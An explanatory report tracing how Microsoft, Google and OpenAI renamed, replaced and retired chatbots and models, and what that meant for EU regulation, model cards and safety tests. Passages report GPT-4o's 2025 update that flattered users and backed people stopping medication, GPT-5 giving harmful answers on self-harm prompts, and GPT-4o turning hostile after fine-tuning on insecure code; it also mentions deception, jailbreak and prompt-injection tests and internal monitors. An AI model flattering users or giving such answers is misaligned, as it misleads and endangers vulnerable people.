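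heise online's *Hallucinations* reported that Microsoft's reply did not satisfy the Commission. On 17 May the Commission sent a legally binding request for internal documents and data that Microsoft had not disclosed, with a deadline of 27 May. The European Commission's *Commission compels Microsoft to provide information under the Digital Services Act* (2024) named two features, "Copilot in Bing" and "Image Creator by Designer". The Commission suspected that Bing might have breached the DSA over false answers, the spread of deepfakes and automated manipulation that could mislead voters. If Microsoft missed the deadline, the Commission could fine it up to 1% of its annual income or worldwide turnover, and add periodic penalties.

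Such a request is a step in an investigation and does not establish a breach. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) reviews enforcement against designated services up to August 2026 and lists fines for X, Temu and AliExpress but no case against Bing.

Renaming Bing Chat did not hinder the Commission. Microsoft had to include the chatbot in Bing's risk assessment under either name, because the duty came from Bing's designation and the chatbot was a feature of Bing.

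Designation also requires a yearly independent audit. In an audit published by Microsoft (2024), Deloitte examined Bing's compliance with 35 requirements for the period from August 2023 to May 2024. Bing met 27 and failed three, and Deloitte lacked enough evidence to judge the other five. Under the DSA's rules, these results made the overall conclusion negative. Deloitte gave no opinion on the design or operation of Bing's algorithms, so meeting all 35 requirements would not have shown that the chatbot's answers were reliable.

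### Copilot leaves Bing

When Microsoft renamed the chatbot in November 2023, it also opened a separate website for it, copilot.microsoft.com. For almost a year, it continued to count Copilot as part of Bing in the reports the DSA requires. On 1 October 2024, it launched "a separate consumer service" (Microsoft, 2025), also named Microsoft Copilot and at the same web address. It then phased out Copilot in Bing (Microsoft, *Report March 2025*, 2025).

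| Period of Bing's DSA report | Generative AI features that Microsoft included |
|---|---|
| January to June 2024 | Microsoft Copilot, including Copilot in Bing; Image Creator |
| July to December 2024 | Copilot in Bing, until 30 September; Image Creator |
| January to June 2025 | Copilot Search; Image Creator |
| January to June 2026 | Copilot Search; Image Creator; Video Creator |

Copilot Search arranges Bing's search results into an AI-generated page. It remains part of Bing and is a different product from the Copilot chatbot.

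Microsoft's reports on Bing stopped including figures on user restrictions for Copilot after it became a separate service. In its report for the first half of 2024, Microsoft (2024) disclosed that it had restricted Copilot users temporarily in 68 cases and permanently in 20, all for attempts to bypass the safety systems. For July to September, it reported 24 temporary and eight permanent restrictions.

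Microsoft's *Report March 2026* (2026) rates Bing's remaining risks to elections and civic discourse as "Low". The AI features it describes do not include the separate Copilot chatbot, so voters who use Copilot cannot assume the rating applies to it.

### Whether the duty reaches Copilot in 2026

The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, adding it to a list that had contained only Google Search and Bing. Copilot is not on the list. Bing's designation clearly covers Copilot Search, but Microsoft treats the separate Copilot site and app as outside the designation.

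The Commission's public statements give some support to Microsoft's position. According to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*, the Commission indicated in October 2025 that large AI models could fall under the DSA if they were part of a service it had already designated. That condition fits the chatbot before October 2024 better than the separate service it became.

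One could still argue that Copilot should be assessed under the DSA as a system related to Bing. The DSA requires a designated company to assess its service and "related systems". *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) suggests that this could include ChatGPT's ordinary chat function, which does not always search the web. The argument would be weaker for Copilot, because ChatGPT's search and chat functions belong to one product, whereas Microsoft now presents Bing and Copilot as two.

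The Commission could also designate Copilot directly. It classified ChatGPT as a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it can answer questions by searching the web, and the same reasoning could apply to Copilot if it had enough users. Microsoft's *EU Digital Services Act information* gives a figure only for Bing, about 155 million users a month in the second half of 2025, which does not show whether Copilot reaches the threshold of 45 million. Apart from any duties under the AI Act, the chatbot that began as Bing Chat will in practice remain outside the DSA's requirements for risk assessments and yearly audits, which apply to Bing, until the Commission designates Copilot or rules that Bing's duties extend to it.

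## Bard becomes Gemini

Google launched its chatbot Bard in March 2023, replaced the model behind it twice within nine months, and renamed the chatbot Gemini on 8 February 2024. Google's newest model family was already called Gemini, so the chatbot and the models now shared a name.

### Three models under the name Bard

At launch, Bard ran on a lighter version of LaMDA, a language model that Google had built for conversation. Google moved it to PaLM 2, a more capable model, in May 2023 and to Gemini Pro in December. The move to Gemini Pro at first covered only English and left out the UK and the EU, so that December, Bard users in New York and Dublin could get answers from different models.

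| Period | Chatbot | Main model | Where Google described the model's safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| March to May 2023 | Bard | LaMDA | research paper, 2022 |
| May to December 2023 | Bard | PaLM 2 | technical report, May 2023 |
| December 2023 to February 2024 | Bard | Gemini Pro, still PaLM 2 in some places | Gemini 1.0 report, December 2023 |
| from February 2024 | **Gemini** | Gemini Pro, or Ultra 1.0 for subscribers | Gemini 1.0 report |

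None of these documents is a safety report on Bard itself. The PaLM 2 report warns that Google's products add their own processing before and after the model and that the underlying models may change, so a product's performance may differ from the published results. Anyone looking for Bard's safety results had to find out which model it was running on at the time and allow for filters that the report did not cover.

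The older documents are also harder to find now. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index that Google describes as comprehensive in its cards, goes back only to Gemini 1.0, so it has no entry for LaMDA or PaLM 2, which between them ran Bard for most of 2023.

Google said it chose the new name because Bard had always been meant to give people direct access to its models, and Gemini was its most capable model family. 9to5Google's *The Gemini name* objected that a product and a model should not share a name, and preferred OpenAI's practice of calling the technology GPT and the service ChatGPT. The objection is a strong one for anyone trying to follow safety tests, because a statement that Google has tested "Gemini" might now refer to the app, one model or the whole family. The name Bard did not identify the underlying model, but it could not be mistaken for a model's name. A model's full name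 does not identify a product either, since Google distributed Gemini 3.1 Pro through six channels, including the Gemini app, the research tool NotebookLM and the coding tool Antigravity.

### The Irish regulator asks about Bard, then about PaLM 2

Ireland's Data Protection Commission is Google's lead privacy regulator in the EU because the company's European headquarters are in Dublin. In June 2023, shortly before Bard's planned EU launch, the commission disclosed that Google had not shown it a data protection impact assessment for the chatbot. Such an assessment is a written analysis of the risks to people whose data a company uses, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires one before any processing likely to carry a high risk. Google postponed the launch.

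Bard opened in the EU on 13 July 2023, after Google had given users more information and more control over their data. Google also agreed to carry out a review and report to the commission three months after the launch. The report was due in October 2023, four months before the renaming, so Google could not have used the new name to avoid it. Neither Google nor the commission appears to have published the report, and outsiders cannot tell whether the commission continued its follow-up after Bard became Gemini.

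The next public step concerned a model, PaLM 2, instead of the chatbot. On 12 September 2024 the Data Protection Commission (2024) opened a formal inquiry into whether Google Ireland Limited had met any obligation to carry out an impact assessment before using Europeans' personal data to develop PaLM 2. The 2023 talks over Bard had not settled this, since a company can assess how a chatbot handles its users' conversations without assessing how it trained the model.

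By then PaLM 2 was 16 months old and Google had largely replaced it. The chatbot had moved to Gemini models, and Google had closed the PaLM API a month earlier. But PaLM 2 still powered some Google services, such as email summaries, according to Decision Marketing's *Google faces GDPR probe over PaLM2 AI programme*.

Replacing the model does not end the inquiry, because the duty concerns what Google did or failed to do before it processed the data, and the legal entity under investigation still exists. A fine for failing to carry out a required assessment can reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, whether or not anyone still uses the model. An order to change how Google runs PaLM 2 would achieve much less once the model has been replaced.

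The commission's announcement of the inquiry mentions only PaLM 2, which Ramirez-Camara's *Google is the latest LLM developer under scrutiny* calls the precursor of the Gemini models. A finding against Google would therefore not establish that it had also failed to assess the risks before training Gemini. The commission gave no timetable and does not appear to have announced a decision since.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro arrives without a model card

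Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, labelled it "Experimental", and said it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Within days it had opened the model to all of the Gemini app's hundreds of millions of free users without publishing a model card.

Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, identified three sets of promises that Google appeared to have broken: the White House commitments, the Seoul commitments, and a code of conduct that the G7 countries agreed in October 2023, which also calls for public reports on advanced systems. A Google spokesperson told them on 2 April that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming", but did not answer when asked whether the British or American government institutes that test AI models had examined this one.

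The next day Google gave a different explanation. Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product, told TechCrunch that the model had no card because it was an experimental release. According to TIME's summary of Doshi's account, Google gives such models a limited release, collects feedback and improves them, then publishes the card at the production launch.

The documents came out in stages over the next three months.

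| Date in 2025 | Label on the newest version | What Google published |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Experimental | no safety results |
| 16 April | Preview | a short card with a brief section on safety tests |
| 28 April | Preview | a 17-page update with specific evaluations and a mention of unnamed outside testers |
| 9 May | Preview (05-06) | a revised card covering the March and May versions |
| June | none | a technical report on the Gemini 2.5 family and a card for the finished model |

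The first model card appeared 22 days after the release. Fortune reported that it was six pages long, and TIME reported eight. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a non-profit, called its safety information "meager". Google replied that any suggestion it had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate". The 28 April update was the first version to give readers much to assess. Google concluded in it that the model had improved significantly in areas such as hacking but was not yet dangerous.

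On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini. The campaign group PauseAI UK organised the letter, and three more parliamentarians have since signed it. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) accuses the company of "a troubling breach of trust". It demands that Google treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish a timetable for future safety reports, and state for each release which governments and outside organisations tested the model and when.

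Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and its models undergo rigorous checks, "including by UK AISI and other third-party testers". UK AISI is the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body. Google also told TIME that Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis were among the other testers. But it acknowledged that the institute received the model only after 25 March, so the institute's checks could not have informed the decision to release it.

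Some of the accusations are stronger than others. Google says it tested the model before release, and nothing published contradicts that. The White House text sets no deadline for reports. PauseAI's own background paper, *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, argues that Google broke only the spirit of the Seoul promise to assess risks before deployment, but explicitly broke the promise to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments take part.

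The second charge is stronger. The words "if at all" mean Google could have complied in April by saying that no government had tested the model before release. Instead, it declined to answer reporters, then mentioned testers without naming them, and named them five months after the release, when another news outlet asked. Nolan also reports the letter's complaint that the card lacked any substantive detail about external evaluations (*British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, 2025).

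### Whether "experimental" can postpone a promise

A company has reasonable grounds to wait before publishing a full report on an experimental model. The model may change within weeks, and a company that wrote a full report on every trial version would spend much of its effort describing models it was about to replace. Google replaced the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro after six weeks. A trial with a few hundred selected testers also exposes far fewer people to a model's faults than a general launch.

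That argument depends on the trial being small, but this one was open to anyone with a free account. The White House commitment to report applies to "significant public releases" and the Seoul commitments refer to deployment. Neither makes an exception for models that the company regards as unfinished. If a company's own label decided when a model counted as deployed, the company could postpone its duties indefinitely.

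The history of the labels also weakens the case for waiting. According to PauseAI, the "Preview" of 16 April was essentially the same model as the "Experimental" one of 25 March. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) supports this in a footnote to its 9 May revision, which explains that the model previously called "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview" would now appear as "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25)". Google published the card when it called the model a preview and went back to calling it experimental three weeks later, so it could have published the same test results in March.

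A postponed card may also never appear. Google's index of model cards has entries for Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite but none for Gemini 2.0 Pro, which, according to a footnote, Google released "as an experimental model only". Under the practice Doshi described, the card was due at the production launch, but Gemini 2.0 Pro never had a production launch.

OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 in 2025, arguing that the model was "not a frontier model" because OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini did better on many benchmarks. The White House and Seoul commitments limit some duties to the most capable models, so they provide some basis for this label but none for "experimental".

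Google's timing has improved since. It released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026 and Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October, and its index lists their model cards under the same dates. At least one critic complained before those releases. In *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, thezvi objected that Google had launched an upgraded Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode in which the model reasons for longer, without any safety results. Google did report tests in Deep Think mode in the Gemini 3.1 Pro card that February.

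### Tests rerun and results carried over

A model card that appears on time may still contain old results. This is easy to see in the revised Gemini 2.5 Pro card of May 2025, where Google put the March and May versions in adjacent columns.

| Area | March version | May version |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests for harmful content | tested | tested |
| Child safety | tested | tested |
| Cybersecurity | tested | part of the tests repeated |
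| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | tested | "N/A" |
| Machine learning research | tested | "N/A" |
| Deceptive alignment (hidden pursuit of the model's own goals) | tested | "N/A" |

Google attributes the gaps to its safety framework, which defines critical capability levels at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. Google sets an alert threshold well below each critical level. If a model stays under the threshold, Google assumes that no model it develops before the next regular round of tests will reach the critical level. The March version had crossed only one alert threshold, for help with cyberattacks, so Google repeated some of those tests on the May version and relied on the March results for the rest.

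The assumption looks reasonable for this update. On the cybersecurity benchmark that Google repeated, the March version solved 21 of 48 challenges and the May version solved 22. The score on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, rose from 70.4% to 75.6%, while scores on science and mathematics questions fell slightly. These figures show no sign of a sudden jump in knowledge of weapons. The method is riskier when models improve quickly between test rounds, and it works only if Google notices a jump and tests again, which it promises to do.

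Google evaluated Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, more thoroughly. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), the company ran a full evaluation under its safety framework, mostly in Deep Think mode, and found that the model reached none of the critical levels. The average score on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks scored relative to human experts, rose from 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro to 1.27. The new model was also better at cyberattacks and, like its predecessor, exceeded the alert threshold for them. Readers would have missed both changes if Google had reused the old figures.

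The everyday safety results are harder to interpret because Google's card gives them only as differences from Gemini 3 Pro. Violations of Google's content policies rose by 0.10 percentage points in text and 0.11 points across languages, and fell by 0.33 points for prompts with images. A rise of 0.10 points is trivial if the earlier rate was 5%, but it doubles the rate if the earlier one was 0.10%. Google says its staff checked the failures by hand and found that nearly all were false alarms or not serious.

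Google warns against working back through earlier cards to recover the rates, because it keeps revising the tests and the results in one card are not directly comparable with those in previous cards. In the 3.1 Pro card, the heading of the results table lists Gemini 3.0 Pro as the baseline, but a footnote on tone lists Gemini 2.5 Pro. The footnote looks like a remnant of an earlier card.

Google refers readers of the 3.1 Pro card to the Gemini 3 Pro card for much of the remaining information, including training data, known limitations, safety policies and safeguards. This avoids repetition when nothing has changed, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) is more detailed than the cards before it. But if a company revises or removes the older card, it also changes what readers can learn about the newer model.

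The smaller Flash models have a longer chain of references. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, the sections on safety policies and evaluation methods refer to the card for 3.6 Flash. *Gemini 3.6 Flash* refers to *Gemini 3.5 Flash*, which refers to the December 2025 card for Gemini 3 Flash. A customer who wants to know which policies Google tested 3.7 Flash against therefore has to open four documents.

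Comparing each model only with the previous one can also hide a gradual decline. If a model breaks the rules in 1.0% of tests and each of four updates adds 0.3 percentage points, the final rate is 2.2%, more than double the original, even though each card could fairly describe the new model as similar to the last. There is no evidence that this has happened to Gemini, but the published differences would not reveal it. Publishing the rates themselves, or comparing each model with a fixed baseline, would make such a decline visible.

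According to Google DeepMind, the framework has had four versions since May 2024, the latest from April 2026. Tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro in spring 2025 covered four areas of risk. Google later added harmful manipulation, so tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro covered five. An older model's results cannot replace tests in an area that Google did not assess at the time.

### The Gemini 4 documents

Alongside the card for Gemini 4 Argon, Google published a long report, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). It contains separate capability assessments for weapons, cybersecurity, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It also covers attempts to get around the safeguards, and has a section on independent external testing for each of the three kinds of misuse. Readers got information about outside testing of Argon that month, whereas Google took five months to name its testers for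 Gemini 2.5 Pro. A separate assessment for each area does not by itself establish that Google reran every test in it, and an outsider would need a date and a model identifier for each result to confirm that.

Google limited the first release of Gemini 4 Carbon, Argon's successor, in a way it had not limited the "experimental" release of Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (Franzen, 2026) reports that on 28 October only selected cybersecurity defenders received access, while Google gathered feedback and worked on the safeguards. Google opened Carbon to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*).

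On 23 November, 13 days later, Google's index of model cards still listed Argon as the only Gemini 4 model. Google also issues separate reports, so it may have published Carbon's safety results elsewhere, but a customer who checked the index would not have found them. Argon's results are a poor substitute for Carbon's, even for customers whose Argon requests Google will redirect to Carbon from 15 December. Google promoted Carbon as better at cybersecurity, where earlier Gemini models had already crossed an alert threshold, and Franzen notes that Carbon gave more false answers than Argon on a test of factual knowledge.

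## GPT-4o is replaced and retired

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model from May 2024 until August 2025, when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5. OpenAI brought it back after subscribers protested, then removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026. Developers can still use it through the API until January 2027. OpenAI published only one system card for GPT-4o, although it changed the model repeatedly.

### One card and many versions

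The table lists the main events and any safety document OpenAI issued with them.

| Date | Event | Safety document |
|---|---|---|
| 13 May 2024 | release in ChatGPT and the API | none until the system card of 8 August |
| 25 March 2025 | image generation added | addendum |
| 25 April 2025 | update that made the model flatter users | none, but two explanations after its withdrawal |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 replaces GPT-4o in ChatGPT | GPT-5 system card |
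| August 2025 | GPT-4o returns for paying subscribers | none |
| 13 February 2026 | removal from ChatGPT for most users | none |
| 17 February 2026 | end of `chatgpt-4o-latest` in the API | none |
| 3 April 2026 | removal from business customers' custom GPTs | none |
| 23 October 2026 | scheduled end of the May 2024 snapshot | none |
| January 2027 | scheduled end of the last general-purpose snapshots | none |

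OpenAI published GPT-4o's system card 87 days after releasing the model. It rated the model's overall risk as medium because GPT-4o's writing slightly exceeded the threshold for persuasion. The ratings for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomy were low. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list of tracked risks in April 2025, so its system card for GPT-5 has no persuasion rating.

OpenAI published an addendum to GPT-4o's system card for image generation because it was a new ability, but published none for changes to the way the model talked to people. In May 2025, the company said it had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in ChatGPT within a year. That spring, the system card still described tests on versions that ChatGPT users no longer had.

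### The flattering update

One of those updates, which OpenAI released on 25 April 2025, made GPT-4o agree with almost anything. Users posted examples in which it praised absurd business plans and supported people who had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

According to OpenAI, it had added a new training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People tend to reward agreement, and the new signal weakened the one that had limited flattery. The update had passed OpenAI's usual safety tests, and users in a small live trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree, and released the update.

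OpenAI also admitted that it had not announced the update properly because it expected the change to be subtle. It promised to treat problems of this kind as a reason to block a launch, and to tell users about future updates, even subtle ones. These promises concern the company's procedures, so they still applied after GPT-4o was gone. OpenAI included sycophancy tests in the GPT-5 system card.

The promise to announce an update is weaker than a promise to publish test results with it. On 15 August 2025, eight days after launch, OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer and announced the change without publishing an addendum to the system card. It changed the model again on 3 October to improve its responses to people in distress, and published the test results 24 days later in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

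### Two removals from ChatGPT

OpenAI first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on the day it launched GPT-5. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that the company reversed the decision within 24 hours. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), some people had become attached to the model, which had a complacent, people-pleasing style. Subscribers missed a quality close to the one OpenAI had tried to correct in April.

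A few days after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "plenty of notice" if the company ever withdrew GPT-4o again. OpenAI announced the second removal on 29 January 2026, 15 days before it took effect. Its six-month notice policy applies only to the API, so ChatGPT subscribers had only Altman's promise to rely on.

OpenAI justified the removal partly on the grounds that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure probably understates demand, because only paying customers could select the model and most ChatGPT users don't pay. If 5% of users had the option, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose it.

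According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, users' conversations and custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT that customers set up with their own instructions) moved automatically to the closest newer model. A company that had checked its custom GPT on GPT-4o therefore kept the same assistant, but it now ran on a different model. ChatGPT's voice and image features did not change. OpenAI explained that they use separate models with a base model similar to GPT-4o's, so closely related models remained in use after "GPT-4o" was retired.

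Developers faced a different schedule. OpenAI shut down the alias `chatgpt-4o-latest`, the closest match to the model ChatGPT users had been talking to, four days after removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT. It recommended `gpt-5.1-chat-latest` as the replacement, then shut that down too on 23 July 2026. A developer who switched on the last possible day had five months before having to switch again. GPT-4o's dated snapshots have stayed available much longer, and the last of them are due to shut down about a month after the original GPT-5 snapshot.

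### Whether GPT-5 was safer

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 compares the new everyday chat model with GPT-4o. On a sycophancy test where lower is better, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the new model scored 0.052. In a sample of real conversations, sycophantic answers were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones. The rate of false factual statements was 26% lower.

GPT-5's chat model scored better than GPT-4o on requests for help with crime, but worse on several other categories of harmful request, including some kinds of hateful content. OpenAI also trained the two models differently, teaching GPT-4o mainly to comply or refuse and GPT-5 to give "safe completions", which help as much as possible without crossing a safety limit. For example, GPT-5 might explain in general terms why two household chemicals are dangerous together but leave out the quantities.

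The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that campaigns against online harm, thought this had made the model worse. For its report *The Illusion of AI Safety*, published in October 2025, it sent the same 120 prompts to both models. Quinn reports in *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats* that the prompts covered self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and substance abuse.

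| | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 52 of 120 (43%) | 63 of 120 (53%) |
| Answers that invited the user to continue | 9% | 99% |

In one case, the Center asked for a fictional suicide note addressed to the user's parents. GPT-4o refused, but GPT-5 wrote it. The Center concluded that safe completion was less effective than refusal and urged EU regulators to intervene under the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, according to MLex's *OpenAI’s latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO’s research says* (2025).

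The difference in harmful answers is too small to be conclusive. If the answers are treated as two independent samples, the gap of 9 percentage points has a margin of error of about 13 points either way. Both models received the same prompts, so a prompt-by-prompt comparison would be more precise. The result also depends on who scores the answers, because a researcher who would have preferred a refusal may judge a safe completion that gives partial information to be harmful, while OpenAI may judge it acceptable.

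The second row is not open to the same doubt. GPT-5 almost always ended by offering to do more, while GPT-4o rarely did. This change of style is harmless when the answer is a recipe, but it makes any harmful answer, such as advice on hiding an eating disorder, more likely to lead to another.

OpenAI replied that the test did not reflect improvements it made in early October, including an updated GPT-5, the routing of sensitive conversations to safer models, and parental controls. The Center also appears to have used the API, which lacks some of the ChatGPT app's safeguards. These are fair objections to treating the result as a description of ChatGPT in mid-October, but they don't rebut the finding about the model that had replaced GPT-4o in August.

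OpenAI's own figures give some support to the criticism of the August version. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares the August and October versions on conversations chosen because earlier models had handled them poorly. A score of 1 would mean every answer was acceptable.

| Category | 15 August version | 3 October version |
|---|---|---|
| Non-violent hate | 0.800 | 0.853 |
| Personal data | 0.876 | 0.908 |
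| Threatening harassment | 0.653 | 0.706 |
| Sexual exploitation | 0.785 | 0.910 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.906 | 0.959 |
| Extremism | 0.933 | 0.925 |

OpenAI reported that 77% of the August version of GPT-5's answers in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm were acceptable, compared with 91% for the October version. Clinicians recruited by OpenAI also found that the October version gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o, depending on the topic. That comparison is the best evidence that GPT-5 became safer than GPT-4o for people in distress, though OpenAI organised the study. For the first eight weeks after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, the evidence supports only the claim that it flattered people less and made fewer factual errors, because nobody had yet shown that it was safer for someone at risk of suicide.

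### When a new version needs new tests

OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, contains the company's rules on when to test for dangerous capabilities. The version of April 2025 has two thresholds, High and Critical, in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It requires tests in four situations:

- OpenAI plans to release a frontier model.
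- An agentic system, meaning one that carries out tasks on its own, substantially extends what AI can do, even if OpenAI uses it only internally.
- OpenAI changes how it offers an existing model, for example by releasing the weights, so that the earlier report no longer reasonably applies.
- An incremental update, or a smaller model trained from a larger one, turns out to be unexpectedly much more capable.

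The rule on incremental updates is partly circular, because OpenAI has to measure an update's abilities somehow before it can know that they have risen unexpectedly. None of the four rules would have caught the flattering version of GPT-4o, because it was no better at hacking or biology than the version before it and the framework does not track flattery.

OpenAI also weakened a promise about fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a chosen set of examples. The 2023 framework committed the company to test versions fine-tuned for a particular misuse, with safeguards removed, to estimate what a determined attacker could achieve. The 2025 version instead calls for tests on a variant that rarely refuses requests. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out that the company had left this change off its published list of revisions. He read the new text as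 requiring tests of fine-tuned versions only for models whose weights OpenAI releases.

Fine-tuning can change a model in unintended ways. In February 2025, researchers including Owain Evans fine-tuned GPT-4o on thousands of examples of insecure code. About 20% of the time, the fine-tuned model gave hostile or harmful answers to selected questions unrelated to programming. Tests of GPT-4o before this fine-tuning could not have revealed the behavior.

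OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was "not a frontier model", which shows how much the company's rules depend on the word "frontier". The model came out in the API on 14 April 2025, the day before OpenAI published the new framework. When it reached ChatGPT a month later, OpenAI put some of its safety scores on a web page, and Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, added that it introduced no new ways of interacting with a model.

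The argument is reasonable for help with weapons, where a weaker model is unlikely to add much danger. It is less convincing for ordinary behaviour, because a weaker model can still be easier to misuse. Evans found that GPT-4.1 became misaligned more often than GPT-4o after the same kind of fine-tuning. OpenAI also recommended GPT-4.1 as the replacement for GPT-4.5, which did have a system card. A similar gap appeared in 2026, when OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking did not cover the Pro version.

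### What an addendum retests

OpenAI now documents many new versions in addenda to earlier system cards. The *GPT‑5.1 Instant and GPT‑5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) describes the safety measures as "largely the same" as those in the GPT-5 card, so readers need both documents.

Addenda in the GPT-6 series contain more new tests. OpenAI released its flagship GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 with a full card, and followed it on 26 October with OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra. OpenAI retested Terra's everyday safety across a wide range:

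- harmful requests in text and images, including requests from users under 18 and tasks that the model carries out as an agent
- resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's refusals) and to prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in material the model reads)
- health advice, mental health conversations and factual errors
- alignment, for example whether the model respects warnings, deceives users, or takes the bait in a hacking exercise that contains a deliberate trap

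Readers still need the parent document, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for much of the background. There, OpenAI explains that it builds its main safety benchmark from difficult cases and runs it without the filters used in ChatGPT, so a failure rate of 10% does not mean that one answer in ten is unsafe. The Astra card also has a section on how OpenAI controls the model internally, using encrypted copies of the weights and monitors that alert staff who can stop a task. The Terra addendum goes straight from the training data to the safety tests.

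A parent card can change before or after an addendum refers to it. OpenAI revised the Astra card on three dates in September. It clarified how the trap test related to the model's training, removed a chart, and corrected Astra's health scores after finding that it had misconfigured the test. It also updated some of the alignment tests and put Astra's new results in an appendix. OpenAI records these revisions in a change log, so readers can work out what the card contained when Terra's addendum appeared. Without the log, a customer who had saved the first version would have no way to know that the health figures were wrong.

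The same card also came to cover other products. On 22 September OpenAI added an appendix on two further models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and a week later another on "dots", a range of always-on agents that run on Astra. In late September, a customer had to look under Astra's name to find Luna's safety results. On 7 October OpenAI gave Luna and Sol a separate document, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), with new tests of jailbreaks, health advice, factual errors and alignment. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* then lists an update of 29 October, the third document on Luna in 37 days, as an addendum to the "GPT-6 Luna System Card".

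A name can also refer to two versions at once. On 6 August 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna in ChatGPT but left the earlier versions running in its coding tool Codex and in ChatGPT Work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) calls them the July and August versions. Someone who used "GPT-5.6 Sol" in both ChatGPT and Codex that week was using two models, and only a reader of the safety document would know which results belonged to which model.

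Readers cannot tell from the word "addendum" how thoroughly OpenAI tested a model. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), for a model aimed at life scientists, includes new tests for the capabilities that the Preparedness Framework tracks. The tests cover virology, laboratory procedures and several kinds of protein and virus prediction, as well as cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. GPT-6.2, released only 11 weeks after Astra, got a full card, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), with a separate assessment for each tracked area.

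None of this lets a reader trace progress from GPT-4o to the present. Like Google, OpenAI keeps revising its tests and warns against comparing new scores with those in older cards. Its figures for earlier models may come from later versions than the ones it originally tested. It has also dropped two older prompt injection tests because recent models pass them too easily. Each decision is defensible, but together they mean that OpenAI's published results can show that Astra is safer than GPT-5.6 Sol but not how it compares with GPT-4o. Outsiders can still run that comparison through the API until access to GPT-4o ends in January.

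### Lawsuits about a retired model

People suing OpenAI over GPT-4o have a more pressing need for the old model. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with GPT-4o. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that it had rushed its safety testing to release GPT-4o ahead of a Google launch. Seven more suits over harm linked to GPT-4o followed in November. OpenAI has denied responsibility for Raine's death.

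Retiring a model does not end a case like this, just as it did not end the Irish inquiry into PaLM 2, but it can make the facts harder to establish. A lawyer might want to show that GPT-4o would respond dangerously to the same messages again, or that a simple safeguard would have prevented the dangerous responses. Tests on the flattering update would not help, because Raine died two weeks before its release. The dated snapshots in the API are imperfect substitutes for the version he used, because OpenAI was updating GPT-4o in ChatGPT separately.

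American courts require a party to preserve relevant evidence once it can reasonably foresee a lawsuit. OpenAI had been facing the Raine case for more than five months when it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, so the duty applied to any evidence relevant to that case. The duty doesn't require OpenAI to keep selling the model, and the company could instead store the versions in question and let an expert run them under a court's supervision.

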